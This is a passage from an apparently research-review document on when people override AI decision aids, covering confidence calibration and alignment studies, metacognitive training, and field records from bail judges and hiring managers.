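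Following the more confident side also made people more dependent on the aid's confidence. The feedback group made fewer errors than people without feedback on the 13 of 20 profiles where the aid was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The group made more errors on the other seven, where the aid's confidence was misleading. The aid was right with low confidence on six of these and wrong with high confidence on one. The extra errors therefore probably include many harmful overrides, in which people rejected a right answer because the aid's confidence was low.

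Such cases occur even with a well-calibrated aid, and following the more confident side can still be the best policy overall. How much this policy improves accuracy depends on whether people and the aid find the same profiles hard. Suppose people are right on 90% of the profiles where the aid is confident and 66% of the others, which makes 78% overall. If the aid is also right on 90% of its confident profiles, accepting its answers there and keeping their own on the rest would still leave people at 78%. This may be one reason advice helped so little in the feedback group.

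Cau and Spano tested whether different arrangements of the aid would help people after feedback. In one group of 53, participants answered first and then saw the aid's answer and confidence. Another 53 had a "personalized" aid that took account of their calibration. Most of this second group were overconfident, meaning they had been more confident but less accurate than the aid. The aid showed them its answer immediately when its confidence was high, and only after they had answered when its confidence was low. The researchers hoped people would anchor on the immediate answers, which were usually right.

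| | No aid | Answer first, then see the aid | Personalized aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy during feedback | 62.3% | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy in the main task | 60.4% | 70.3% | 67.1% |
| Overconfident during feedback | 42 of 53 | 49 of 53 | 49 of 53 |
| Overconfident in the main task | 44 of 53 | 25 of 53 | 34 of 53 |

Both kinds of aid raised accuracy, but always copying the aid would have given 75% accuracy. Personalization made no significant difference to accuracy. The personalization was also limited, since 46 of the 53 people received the same treatment.

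People who had the aid also became better calibrated, though only those who answered first improved significantly over people without an aid. Cau and Spano attribute the improvement to people adopting the aid's answers and confidence levels. Borrowing confidence levels from a well-calibrated aid is different from knowing when one's own answers are right.

The reliance rates support this reading. Among overconfident people who answered first, the final answer differed from the aid's on 14% of the profiles where the aid was wrong and 11% of those where it was right. Because the aid was right on 15 profiles and wrong on five, people needed to reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right ones to beat it, but they did so at only about 1.3 times the rate. Final answers differed more often from the personalized aid's, on 24% of the profiles where it was wrong and 18% of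 those where it was right, but the ratio was about the same. These differences between the two arrangements were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### People who overrate or underrate themselves

He and colleagues tried to correct people's views of their own ability with a short tutorial. After the six logic questions, 124 participants worked through four more with the aid. They were shown the right answer each time and, if they had been wrong, an explanation of why it was right and theirs was not. The other 125 answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six final questions of similar difficulty.

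The researchers compared results before and after the tutorial for the 87 people whose first estimates had been wrong. The average error in their estimates fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. People who had overrated themselves appeared to benefit, while those who had underrated themselves did much worse.

| | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after |
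|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 27% | 41% | 68% | 44% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |
| Switch fraction | 31% | 36% | 47% | 48% |

None of the overestimators' improvements met the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues used to allow for testing several hypotheses. The underestimators' losses in the first four rows all met it. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made underestimators feel superior to the aid. They also raise the possibility of algorithm aversion, a tendency to lose confidence in a machine quickly after seeing it make mistakes. The aid was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions.

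Both explanations imply that underestimators would follow the aid less afterward, but their switch fraction barely changed. Average trust in the aid did not change either. A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. People counted as underestimators partly because they had scored unusually well on the first six questions, and as overestimators partly because they had scored unusually badly. That luck should fade on new questions, so both groups should score closer to the average. They did, and the gap in accuracy between them shrank from 27 points to four. Regression to the mean could also explain why people's estimates improved, since the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate had been right.

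Comparing participants with and without the tutorial is a fairer test because the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random. The tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy or to any measure of reliance on the final six questions. He and colleagues argue that its good effect on overestimators and bad effect on underestimators canceled out. They could check this by sorting the 125 people without the tutorial in the same way. If the underestimators in that group also fell from about 73% to 55%, the tutorial did not cause the drop.

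It is also unclear how well the tutorial addressed self-confidence. Participants estimated how many of their final answers were right after they had seen the aid's advice. Someone could overestimate that number because they overrated their own reasoning, or because they overrated the aid and accepted its wrong answers. A tutorial should lead the first person to rely more on the aid and the second to rely on it less.

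### Lowering experts' confidence without practice

Two experiments in *Knowing (not) to know* avoid much of the problem with training because participants received no feedback on their performance while they worked. In the first, 149 German real estate agents predicted apartment listing prices. In the second, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, whose predictions they did not see until the end.

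Some participants, chosen at random, received an explanation of the AI before they started. It had charts showing how each factor affected the AI's predictions in general, plus three examples. These participants judged their own ability more accurately than those who received no explanation, and they delegated more often and more effectively.

These effects appeared mainly when the explanation revealed that the AI weighed the factors differently from the participant, and such participants became less overconfident. The researchers describe a hypothetical loan officer who pays little attention to whether an applicant is a new client and discovers that the AI gives this a lot of weight. She may doubt her judgment of new applicants and delegate those cases to the AI more often, which will improve her delegation if she really is worse at judging them.

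Participants' own prediction methods and their understanding of the AI did not change. This is better evidence than Ma and colleagues' that correcting confidence can improve the use of an aid. But the researchers randomized who saw the explanations, not whose self-knowledge improved, so this conclusion still depends on an assumption. The explanations might also have changed how much people respected the AI, even if they understood it no better.

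The loan officer loses confidence only about new applicants. If most participants reacted this way, the explanations improved their sensitivity. But an expert who became ten points less confident about every case would also be less overconfident and delegate more. That alone could improve the results if the AI is accurate enough.

Experts who delegated a case also did not face an AI answer that contradicted their own. A real estate agent may willingly let the AI price a hard apartment in advance, yet reject its price after working out a different one. It is therefore still unclear whether the explanations would reduce harmful overrides. The researchers could test this by having participants make their own prediction before they see the AI's.

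### Can sensitivity be trained?

The gain from selective overriding depends on sensitivity, so it matters whether training can improve sensitivity as well as calibration. Most of the evidence comes from simple visual tasks without an aid, in which people make hundreds of judgments and psychologists can estimate sensitivity fairly well.

In *Domain-general enhancements of metacognitive ability through adaptive training*, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) gave one group feedback on its confidence judgments and another group feedback on its answers over several sessions. Confidence became more informative only in the group that received feedback on confidence, and the improvement carried over to a memory task.

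Rouy and colleagues (2022) questioned this result in *Metacognitive improvement*. In the original experiment, participants earned no rewards in the baseline session, and the instructions for the confidence scale did not match how the researchers later rewarded its use. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from people learning what the experimenters wanted. Rouy and colleagues fixed both problems in a new experiment and found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

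Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested simple feedback on a much larger group in *The impact of feedback on perceptual decision making and metacognition*. About half of their 518 participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Feedback improved their calibration, but even after seven days of training it had not improved their skill at the task or their metacognitive sensitivity. This fits the idea that people learn from feedback how confident to be overall, but not how to recognize their errors.

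Only one recent experiment with an AI assistant bears on the question, and it is a weak test. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people practiced ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. Some received "metacognitive feedback" from a language model after each practice problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. It roughly halved the odds that people asked the assistant for a complete answer, and raised the odds of a right answer on the test by about 50%.

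The feedback did not detectably change sensitivity. The average type 2 AUC was 0.75 among people who had both the assistant and the feedback, and 0.70 among those who had only the assistant. Based on the group sizes and the spread of scores, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about −0.04 to 0.14, so the feedback could have had a substantial benefit or none. The feedback was also about how people used the assistant and did not cover whether their confidence had been justified.

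Teaching people the task itself may raise their sensitivity more reliably than training in self-knowledge, because skill limits how informative their confidence can be. Someone who learns to read a difficult kind of scan may therefore get better at choosing when to override the aid, even if training in self-knowledge would not have helped.

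## The aid's stated confidence and its effect on human confidence

Many aids display a confidence level with each recommendation. This can help people decide when to override the aid. If the displayed confidence tends to be higher when the aid is right than when it is wrong, it can make a less accurate aid more useful than a more accurate one. But it may also change people's confidence in their own answers. If their confidence moves toward the aid's whether or not they are right, they may lose some of the information they need to decide when to override it.

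### Confidence alignment between people

Psychologists first observed this movement, called confidence alignment or confidence matching, in pairs of people. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Bang and colleagues. Each partner answered a question alone and rated their confidence, then saw the other's answer and rating. A computer took the more confident answer as the pair's joint decision. Over many trials, partners' ratings became more similar than those of people working alone, and feedback strengthened the effect.

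Alignment can help a pair because people use confidence scales differently. Suppose two equally skilled partners disagree. One says 90% when sure and 80% when unsure, while the other says 75% when sure and 60% when unsure. Taking the more confident answer always favors the first partner, even when only the second is sure. If both learn to say 85% when sure and 70% when unsure, the more confident answer comes from the partner who is sure when only one is. In Bang and colleagues' experiment, alignment worked best for partners of similar ability. When ability differs, equal average confidence does not reflect that one partner is right more often.

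Pescetelli and Yeung (2022), in *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, found that partners' confidence can align even when they make no joint decision. Participants worked alone, then saw a partner's answers and confidence before finalizing their own, then worked alone again. Alignment appeared almost immediately, along with a small gain in accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that alignment removes differences in *trait* confidence, a person's general tendency to feel sure, which makes it easier to compare *state* confidence, which varies with the evidence in each case.

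According to research that Blanchard and colleagues cite, the less confident partner's confidence usually shifts more than the other's when the two align, so alignment can raise a pair's average confidence without making it more accurate. If an aid's confidence is fixed, only the person can adjust.

### Forty predictions with an aid

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people's confidence aligns with a machine's. They asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether each of 120 people earned more than $50,000 a year, the same task Ma and colleagues used. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an aid, then 40 alone again. The aid was right on 32 of its 40 profiles (80%), and its average confidence was 80.4%. Without help, participants were right 64% of the time.

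The researchers varied how the final answer was chosen after the participant and the aid had both answered. One-third of participants made the final decision themselves, with the aid as an advisor. For another third, the answer given with more confidence became final. For the rest, the aid's answer became final. Half the participants in each group learned after every prediction whether it was right.

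In all three arrangements, participants answered and rated their confidence before they saw the aid's answer to that profile, so their ratings could reflect the aid's confidence only on earlier profiles. Li and colleagues measured alignment as the gap between a person's average confidence in a stage and the aid's average of 80.4%. The table shows how much this gap changed from the first stage, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

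| | With the aid | Alone again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| No feedback | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| Feedback | −0.32 | −0.18 (not significant) |

The gap between people's confidence and the aid's shrank while they worked with the aid and stayed smaller after it was gone. Whether the aid advised, competed or decided made no detectable difference. Among people who had the aid as an advisor, the gap had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so if the spread was similar elsewhere, average confidence moved only about two points closer to the aid's.

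Feedback had strengthened alignment in Bang and colleagues' pairs, but it weakened alignment here. Li and colleagues think this happened because feedback draws people's confidence toward their own accuracy. For most participants, that meant moving toward 64% and away from the aid's 80%.

When the aid was an advisor, participants also rated their confidence in the final decision. The average gap between these ratings and the aid's was 3.0 points, compared with 7.9 for first answers. Li and colleagues suggest that people partly adopted the aid's confidence along with its answers. That would be reasonable, because 88% of final answers matched the aid's, and someone who nearly always gives the same answer as an aid that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% confident. But the aid's accuracy is no reason to feel surer of a first answer reached without it.

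### When alignment helps calibration

Whether moving toward the aid's confidence improves a person's calibration depends on their accuracy and initial confidence. Li and colleagues distinguish four types of user. The table adds a hypothetical example of each, with an aid that is 80% confident. Bias is in percentage points.

| Type | People in the second stage | Example | Bias at first | After moving 2 points | At 80% confidence |
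|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overconfident and surer than the aid | 25 | 64% right, 90% confident | +26 | +24 | +16 |
| B: overconfident but less sure than the aid | 201 | 64% right, 72% confident | +8 | +10 | +16 |
| C: underconfident but surer than the aid | 0 | 90% right, 85% confident | −5 | −7 | −10 |
| D: underconfident and less sure than the aid | 44 | 70% right, 62% confident | −8 | −6 | +10 |

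Alignment always helps type A and always harms types B and C. It helps type D at first, but the person in the example becomes overconfident once their confidence passes 70%, and is worse calibrated than at the start once it passes 78%. Three-quarters of the participants were type B, so alignment would harm most of them. More people would be type A if the aid were less confident, and Li and colleagues propose giving such aids to overconfident users.

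As evidence, they report that among type B participants of equal accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to the aid's had a higher expected calibration error (the correlation between the confidence gap and the error was −0.80). Among type A participants, those whose confidence was closer to the aid's had a lower error (a correlation of 0.99). But these correlations follow almost automatically from how the error is calculated, because among equally accurate people the more confident ones are more overconfident, with or without an aid.

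Li and colleagues also found that the correlation across people between average confidence and accuracy was 0.17 in the first stage, 0.06 with the aid and 0.03 afterward. They conclude that alignment disrupted the link. It was already weak in the first stage, when accuracy accounted for only 3% of the variation in confidence. Only the first correlation was significant, but that does not show that the decline was significant. If the three stages had involved separate groups of 270 people, the drop from 0.17 to 0.03 would have a *p*-value of about 0.09. A test that accounted for the same people taking part in every stage might give a clearer result.

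There was also little difference in skill to detect. Participants' accuracy over all 120 predictions had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, and luck alone would produce about 4.4 if the profiles were equally hard.

### How alignment could spoil overrides

Alignment could make people's overrides worse by changing their general level of confidence or by making their confidence vary less from case to case.

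The type B user in the table is right 64% of the time and follows whichever side is more confident. Li and colleagues' aid had an average confidence of 80.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. If its confidence followed a bell curve, a user who always felt 72% sure would be more confident than the aid in 19% of cases. If alignment with the aid raised the user's confidence by two points, this would rise to 25%. But if the aid is well calibrated and its errors are independent of the user's, the user is more likely to be right than the aid only when the aid's confidence is below 64%, which happens in about 4% of cases. The user therefore already overrides the aid too often, and alignment makes them do so even more.

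The second change could be more damaging because a different threshold would not fix it. The radiologist in the earlier example is 90% confident on clear scans and 50% confident on murky ones. If each rating moved halfway toward 80%, the new ratings would be 85% and 65%. The type 2 AUC would still be 0.74, and the radiologist would still be surer than the aid only on clear scans. If the ratings moved nine-tenths of the way, they would be 81% and 77%, and small random fluctuations could hide the difference. If they moved all the way, every rating would be 80%, the AUC would be 0.5, and the radiologist could no longer tell which disagreements to contest.

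Li and colleagues' results can't show whether this happened, because they analyzed each person's average confidence. Two participants could both have moved from 72% to 74%, one by adding two points to every rating and the other by giving 74% every time. Each participant gave 40 ratings per stage, so the researchers could compare the average AUC before, during and after using the aid. Forty ratings are too few to score individuals reliably, but 270 people should be enough to detect a substantial change in the group.

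### Calibration and reliance

When the aid was an advisor, people with a higher calibration error more often kept a wrong answer when the advice was right (a correlation of 0.34) and less often gave up a right answer when the advice was wrong (−0.23). Their final accuracy was also lower (−0.22). Li and colleagues explain that people whose confidence had risen above their accuracy relied more on themselves. Ma and colleagues, using the same task, had instead found that poor calibration went with more over-reliance.

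The two studies may contradict each other because they count over-reliance differently. Li and colleagues count only cases where people gave up a right first answer, as a share of all cases. Ma and colleagues also count cases where the person already held the wrong answer. Suppose two people are always 76% confident and switch to the aid's answer in a random 60% of disagreements. One is right 70% of the time and the other 55%, while the aid is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs.

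| | More skilled person | Less skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Over-reliance as Li and colleagues count it | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Over-reliance as Ma and colleagues count it | 72% | 78% |
| Under-reliance as Li and colleagues count it | 9.6% | 14.4% |

Less skilled people are worse calibrated. They also get more answers wrong on their own, so they have fewer chances to give up a right answer and more chances to keep a wrong one. Differences in skill could therefore produce the results of both studies even if calibration had no effect on how people treated the advice.

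When the more confident side's answer became final, people with higher calibration error also had less accurate joint decisions (−0.43). Confidence directly affects the outcome in this arrangement because the computer uses it to choose the final answer. When the two sides disagree, an overconfident person's answer is chosen more often, whether or not it is right.

### Did the aid cause the shift?

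Every participant worked with the aid in the second stage, so Li and colleagues had no control group to show how confidence would have changed without it. People may have become more confident just from 40 rounds of practice. At least 245 of the 270 were less confident than the aid in the second stage, so a general rise in confidence would look much like alignment with the aid. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that some people who had been more confident than the aid became less confident, and that accuracy did not change between stages, which is evidence against learning.

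The first reply is only partly convincing. Regression to the mean would lower some of the highest averages, although average confidence is stable enough that this effect should be small. Li and colleagues' aid had only one average level of confidence. A better test would give several groups the same recommendations with different levels of confidence, such as an average of 65% for one group and 95% for another, while another group worked alone throughout. If alignment is real, the groups' own confidence should move in different directions.

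An exploratory comparison in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) included a group that saw no uncertainty information. People working with a language model rated their self-confidence at 4.25 on average without this information, and at 3.96 when the display marked uncertainty for individual relations within the answer. An aid's uncertainty may therefore lower self-confidence, as we would expect if people align their confidence with the aid's. The study also reports that this display raised confidence in the language model, but that result depends on the analysis. The statistical model's estimates rise from 3.24 to 3.52, while the simple averages fall from 3.58 to 3.44.

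People might also change the confidence they report without changing how confident they feel. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* tested this in human pairs, using how much further information people sought as a sign of their private confidence. Without feedback, participants matched their partner's ratings and changed their search for information accordingly. With feedback and an enforced rule for joint decisions, they matched the ratings but searched as before. Li and colleagues' participants who received no feedback may therefore have felt surer, while some of the others may only have changed how they used the scale. The distinction matters for overrides because a person who decides alone acts on private confidence.

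### Confidence after seeing advice

People's confidence in their final answers can rise even when the aid states no confidence. Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, asked 458 people to classify 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels. One group worked alone, another saw the answer of an AI that was right 77% of the time, and a third saw the AI's certainty as well. People rated their certainty in their final answer from 1 to 4, and the AI's certainty appeared on the same scale. The researchers' regression gives these averages:

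| Group | Certainty when wrong | Certainty when right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.96 | 3.52 | 0.56 |
| AI's answer | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| AI's answer and certainty | 2.88 | 3.55 | 0.67 |

Advice alone made people surer of their answers, especially the wrong ones, so their certainty separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Showing the AI's certainty as well more than reversed this. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who also saw that it was "uncertain" were 0.55 less certain of their right answers and 0.39 less certain of their wrong ones. Those who saw that it was "certain" were 0.10 more certain of their right answers and 0.20 less certain of wrong ones.

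This study has a stronger design than Li and colleagues' because it randomly assigned some participants to receive no advice. It also suggests that matching an aid's confidence case by case can be useful, while moving toward its average level is not. The AI's certainty varied between photographs and helped indicate which answers were right.

However, Taudien and colleagues measured certainty only after the advice. Many of the answers people were now surer of were the AI's, so the figures don't show whether people became better or worse at judging their own. Advice also changed which answers were wrong. If a person and an AI both mistake one breed of dog for another, the AI's agreement makes the person surer of an error that no override would have corrected. Better confidence also did not lead to better use of the AI. Taudien and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same experiment,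 which found that showing people the AI's certainty made them accept its answers less often, even when those answers were right.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's stated certainty affected people's confidence in their decisions more than the correctness of its advice did. Both effects were small, about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

Explanations can raise confidence too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their average confidence was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation didn't improve their accuracy, which had risen substantially, to 49.8%, after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that AI assistance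 on a news classification task was associated with higher confidence whether or not the AI's answers matched the reference labels. When the AI's answers didn't match, the share of participants' answers that did fell from 26% to 18%.

### When stated confidence misleads

An aid's confidence can help only if people read it correctly, and they seem to take it largely at face value. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight "calibrated" puzzles, it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven "miscalibrated" puzzles, it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On the other five, its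 confidence was medium.

The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by two on the miscalibrated ones. Fregosi and colleagues report odds for how people responded to disagreements, which convert to these shares:

| | High-confidence advice | Low-confidence advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers given up when the AI was wrong | 32% | 12% |
| Wrong first answers left uncorrected when the AI was right | 35% | 86% |

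When the AI was confident, people kept 68% of their right answers but only 35% of their wrong ones, so they were fairly selective. When the AI was not confident, they kept 88% of their right answers and failed to correct 86% of their wrong ones. They seem to have treated a low-confidence label as a reason to ignore the advice. Most had little reason to trust themselves, since people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone.

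The two sets of puzzles differed in whether the AI was surer when it was right, which is closer to sensitivity than to calibration. Everyone used the same AI, and its high and low confidence labels matched whether its answers were right on eight of 15 puzzles, so the labels were nearly worthless overall. The 20-point gain therefore shows the effect of a label that people believe and that happens to be right, not what a reliably informative aid would achieve. The two sets also contained different puzzles, always in the same order, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty or learning could have affected the comparison.

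They suggest that people may have sensed the mismatches, because participants rated the AI slightly more useful on calibrated puzzles (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants might equally have rated an answer as more useful because it helped them see the solution. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared people who worked with different aids and found that they struggled to notice poor calibration. Trust did not differ significantly between people with poorly calibrated aids and people with a well-calibrated one. People followed an overconfident aid too often and an underconfident one too seldom.

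### Giving up "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model would usually get wrong.

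In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 6% when they could consult one. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the rate fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake. The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. It paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one.

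| | Declined | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Without payment, access to the AI reduced right answers by almost two-thirds while confidence rose by 46 points. Some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. With payment, participants consulted the AI slightly less often and were right more often, but those with access still lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with eight cents for those without it.

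Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail. Someone who has found that language models usually answer factual questions correctly could reasonably expect the same here. Following the AI's advice could therefore have been sensible delegation, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't be when the advice is usually wrong. The experiments show how much harm misplaced confidence can do, but they don't measure how often people misplace it in ordinary use.

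The researchers also suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, but judging by the confidence ratings, the AI seems to have changed this threshold less than it changed how confident people were. Under the payment rule, people should answer only when they think they are more than 50% likely to be right. With the AI, average confidence was well above that level, so answering nearly every question made sense given what people believed. Without it, average confidence was only 37.7, yet people declined only 21% of the questions, so if anything they answered too readily for how unsure they felt.

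### Believing the partner is a machine

An aid might affect self-confidence before it states an answer or a confidence level. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change of mind* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024), 14 adults judged which of two groups of moving dots was traveling closer to vertical. On each of 576 trials, they answered, said whether they were sure, saw a partner's answer and could then change their own. They believed the partner was another person in some blocks and a machine in others. Both partners were fictitious, had the same accuracy and reported no confidence.

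Participants were less often sure of their first answers when they believed they were working with a machine, although those answers were just as accurate. They also switched answers more often, and their confidence predicted switching better than their accuracy did. They rated their confidence before seeing the partner's answer, so the drop could not have been a reaction to it. Sanchez speculates in Dolan's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (2025) that participants assumed the machine was better at the task and lowered their confidence so that they would rely on it more.

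*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) presents evidence that people hold such assumptions. In seven preregistered experiments, participants watched a human and an artificial agent make choices and estimated how confident each was. They attributed more confidence to the artificial agent even when the two behaved identically. The difference was smaller for judging emotions, and changing participants' beliefs about the agents' ability changed how much confidence they attributed to them.

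If people simply aligned with a partner's apparent confidence, working with a machine should then have made Sanchez and colleagues' participants more confident, but it made them less so. They may instead have compared themselves with a partner they considered superior. Li and colleagues' participants also knew they were working with a machine, so the same comparison would work against the rise in confidence observed in that study. Sanchez and colleagues' experiment cannot show which influence would be stronger when an aid states its confidence, because it had 14 participants, two levels of confidence and a partner that never stated its confidence.

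## Records of real overrides in courts, hiring and stock ordering

Judges, recruiters and stock managers overrule automated aids at work, and their organizations record their decisions. These records cover many more decisions than a typical experiment, and the decisions have real consequences. But the records rarely show how confident the person was, and they often lack the outcome needed to judge whether an override was right.

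### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judges saw an algorithm's scores for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, along with a recommendation to release or detain. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

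Overrides are hard to score when a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released. The court learns whether a released defendant misses a hearing or is arrested, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether none or all of the jailed defendants would have missed a hearing or been arrested.

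They narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Judges worked in shifts, so which judge a defendant faced was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. The method has four steps:

1. Take all defendants whose risk score is below some cutoff. These are the people the algorithm would release if it used that cutoff.
2. For each judge, find the share of this group that the judge released, and the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested (the misconduct rate).
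3. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release share of 100%. Because the judges saw similar defendants, this estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone home.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the cutoff that releases the same share of defendants as the judge did.

The last step keeps leniency out of the comparison. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky but releases more people gets the same score as the algorithm. Their scores can differ only if they disagree about which defendants to release.

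At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random.

The lottery result follows from two misconduct rates. Of the 83% of defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the estimated rate if everyone had been released is only 14.7%. This implies a rate of about 9% for the jailed defendants had they been released, lower than the rate for those the judges did release. The 9% is very uncertain, because a one-point error in the 14.7% changes it by about six points. The 69% is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

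If the lottery result is right, overconfidence alone cannot explain it. A judge with a modest ability to spot risky defendants would still beat a lottery, even if they overrated that ability and ignored the algorithm completely. To do worse than chance, a judge must tend to rate riskier defendants as safer, or be trying to achieve something other than reducing risk.

The 10% who beat the algorithm were about six judges, but with a standard error of six percentage points, there may have been hardly any or more than a dozen. Individual judges' scores are too noisy to say for certain which ones beat it. But after correction for noise, judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases had a correlation of 0.64, so the differences between them were not just luck.

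### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest, whom they call high-skill. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. The groups also had similar years of experience, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

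The researchers suspected that the difference came from *private information*, meaning anything the judge knows that the algorithm does not use. In this court it included the detailed charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and notes from the officer who prepared the report. To test this, they trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the information that the algorithm did use, then estimated the outcomes if the judges had always decided as predicted. The two groups' predicted decisions did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the other judges' real decisions were worse.

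So when the high-skill judges departed from their usual pattern, they tended to have a good reason, while the others mostly added noise. For example, after a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points in the following shifts. The high-skill judges' rate barely changed. This difference between the judges is what high and low sensitivity would look like in a court, although nobody asked them how sure they were.

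Some judges may have had goals other than preventing misconduct, though the law in this city allowed them to consider nothing else. This makes the comparison fairer than it would be for sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different definitions of misconduct. When they weighted each offense by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial gaps in release.

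But other work on bail suggests that judges also respond to how a decision might affect them personally. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election, and returned to normal soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. An election gives judges no new reason to doubt their own reading of a case, so their willingness to override must have changed for another reason. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases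 a defendant on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if things go wrong.

### Hiring against a test

Employers face the same gap in their records as courts, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for a simple service job comparable to data entry or call-center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and let hiring managers overrule it. With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

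Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while leaving a better-rated applicant unhired. They divided the count by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants and that number of jobs:

Exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens not hired + yellows not hired)] ÷ maximum possible

Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The manager hired the yellow over three greens, which makes three exceptions. The maximum is 19, from hiring both reds and a yellow, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

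The main measure of success was how long people stayed, since training took weeks and the median worker left after 99 days. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) hired people who left 6% to 7% sooner. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

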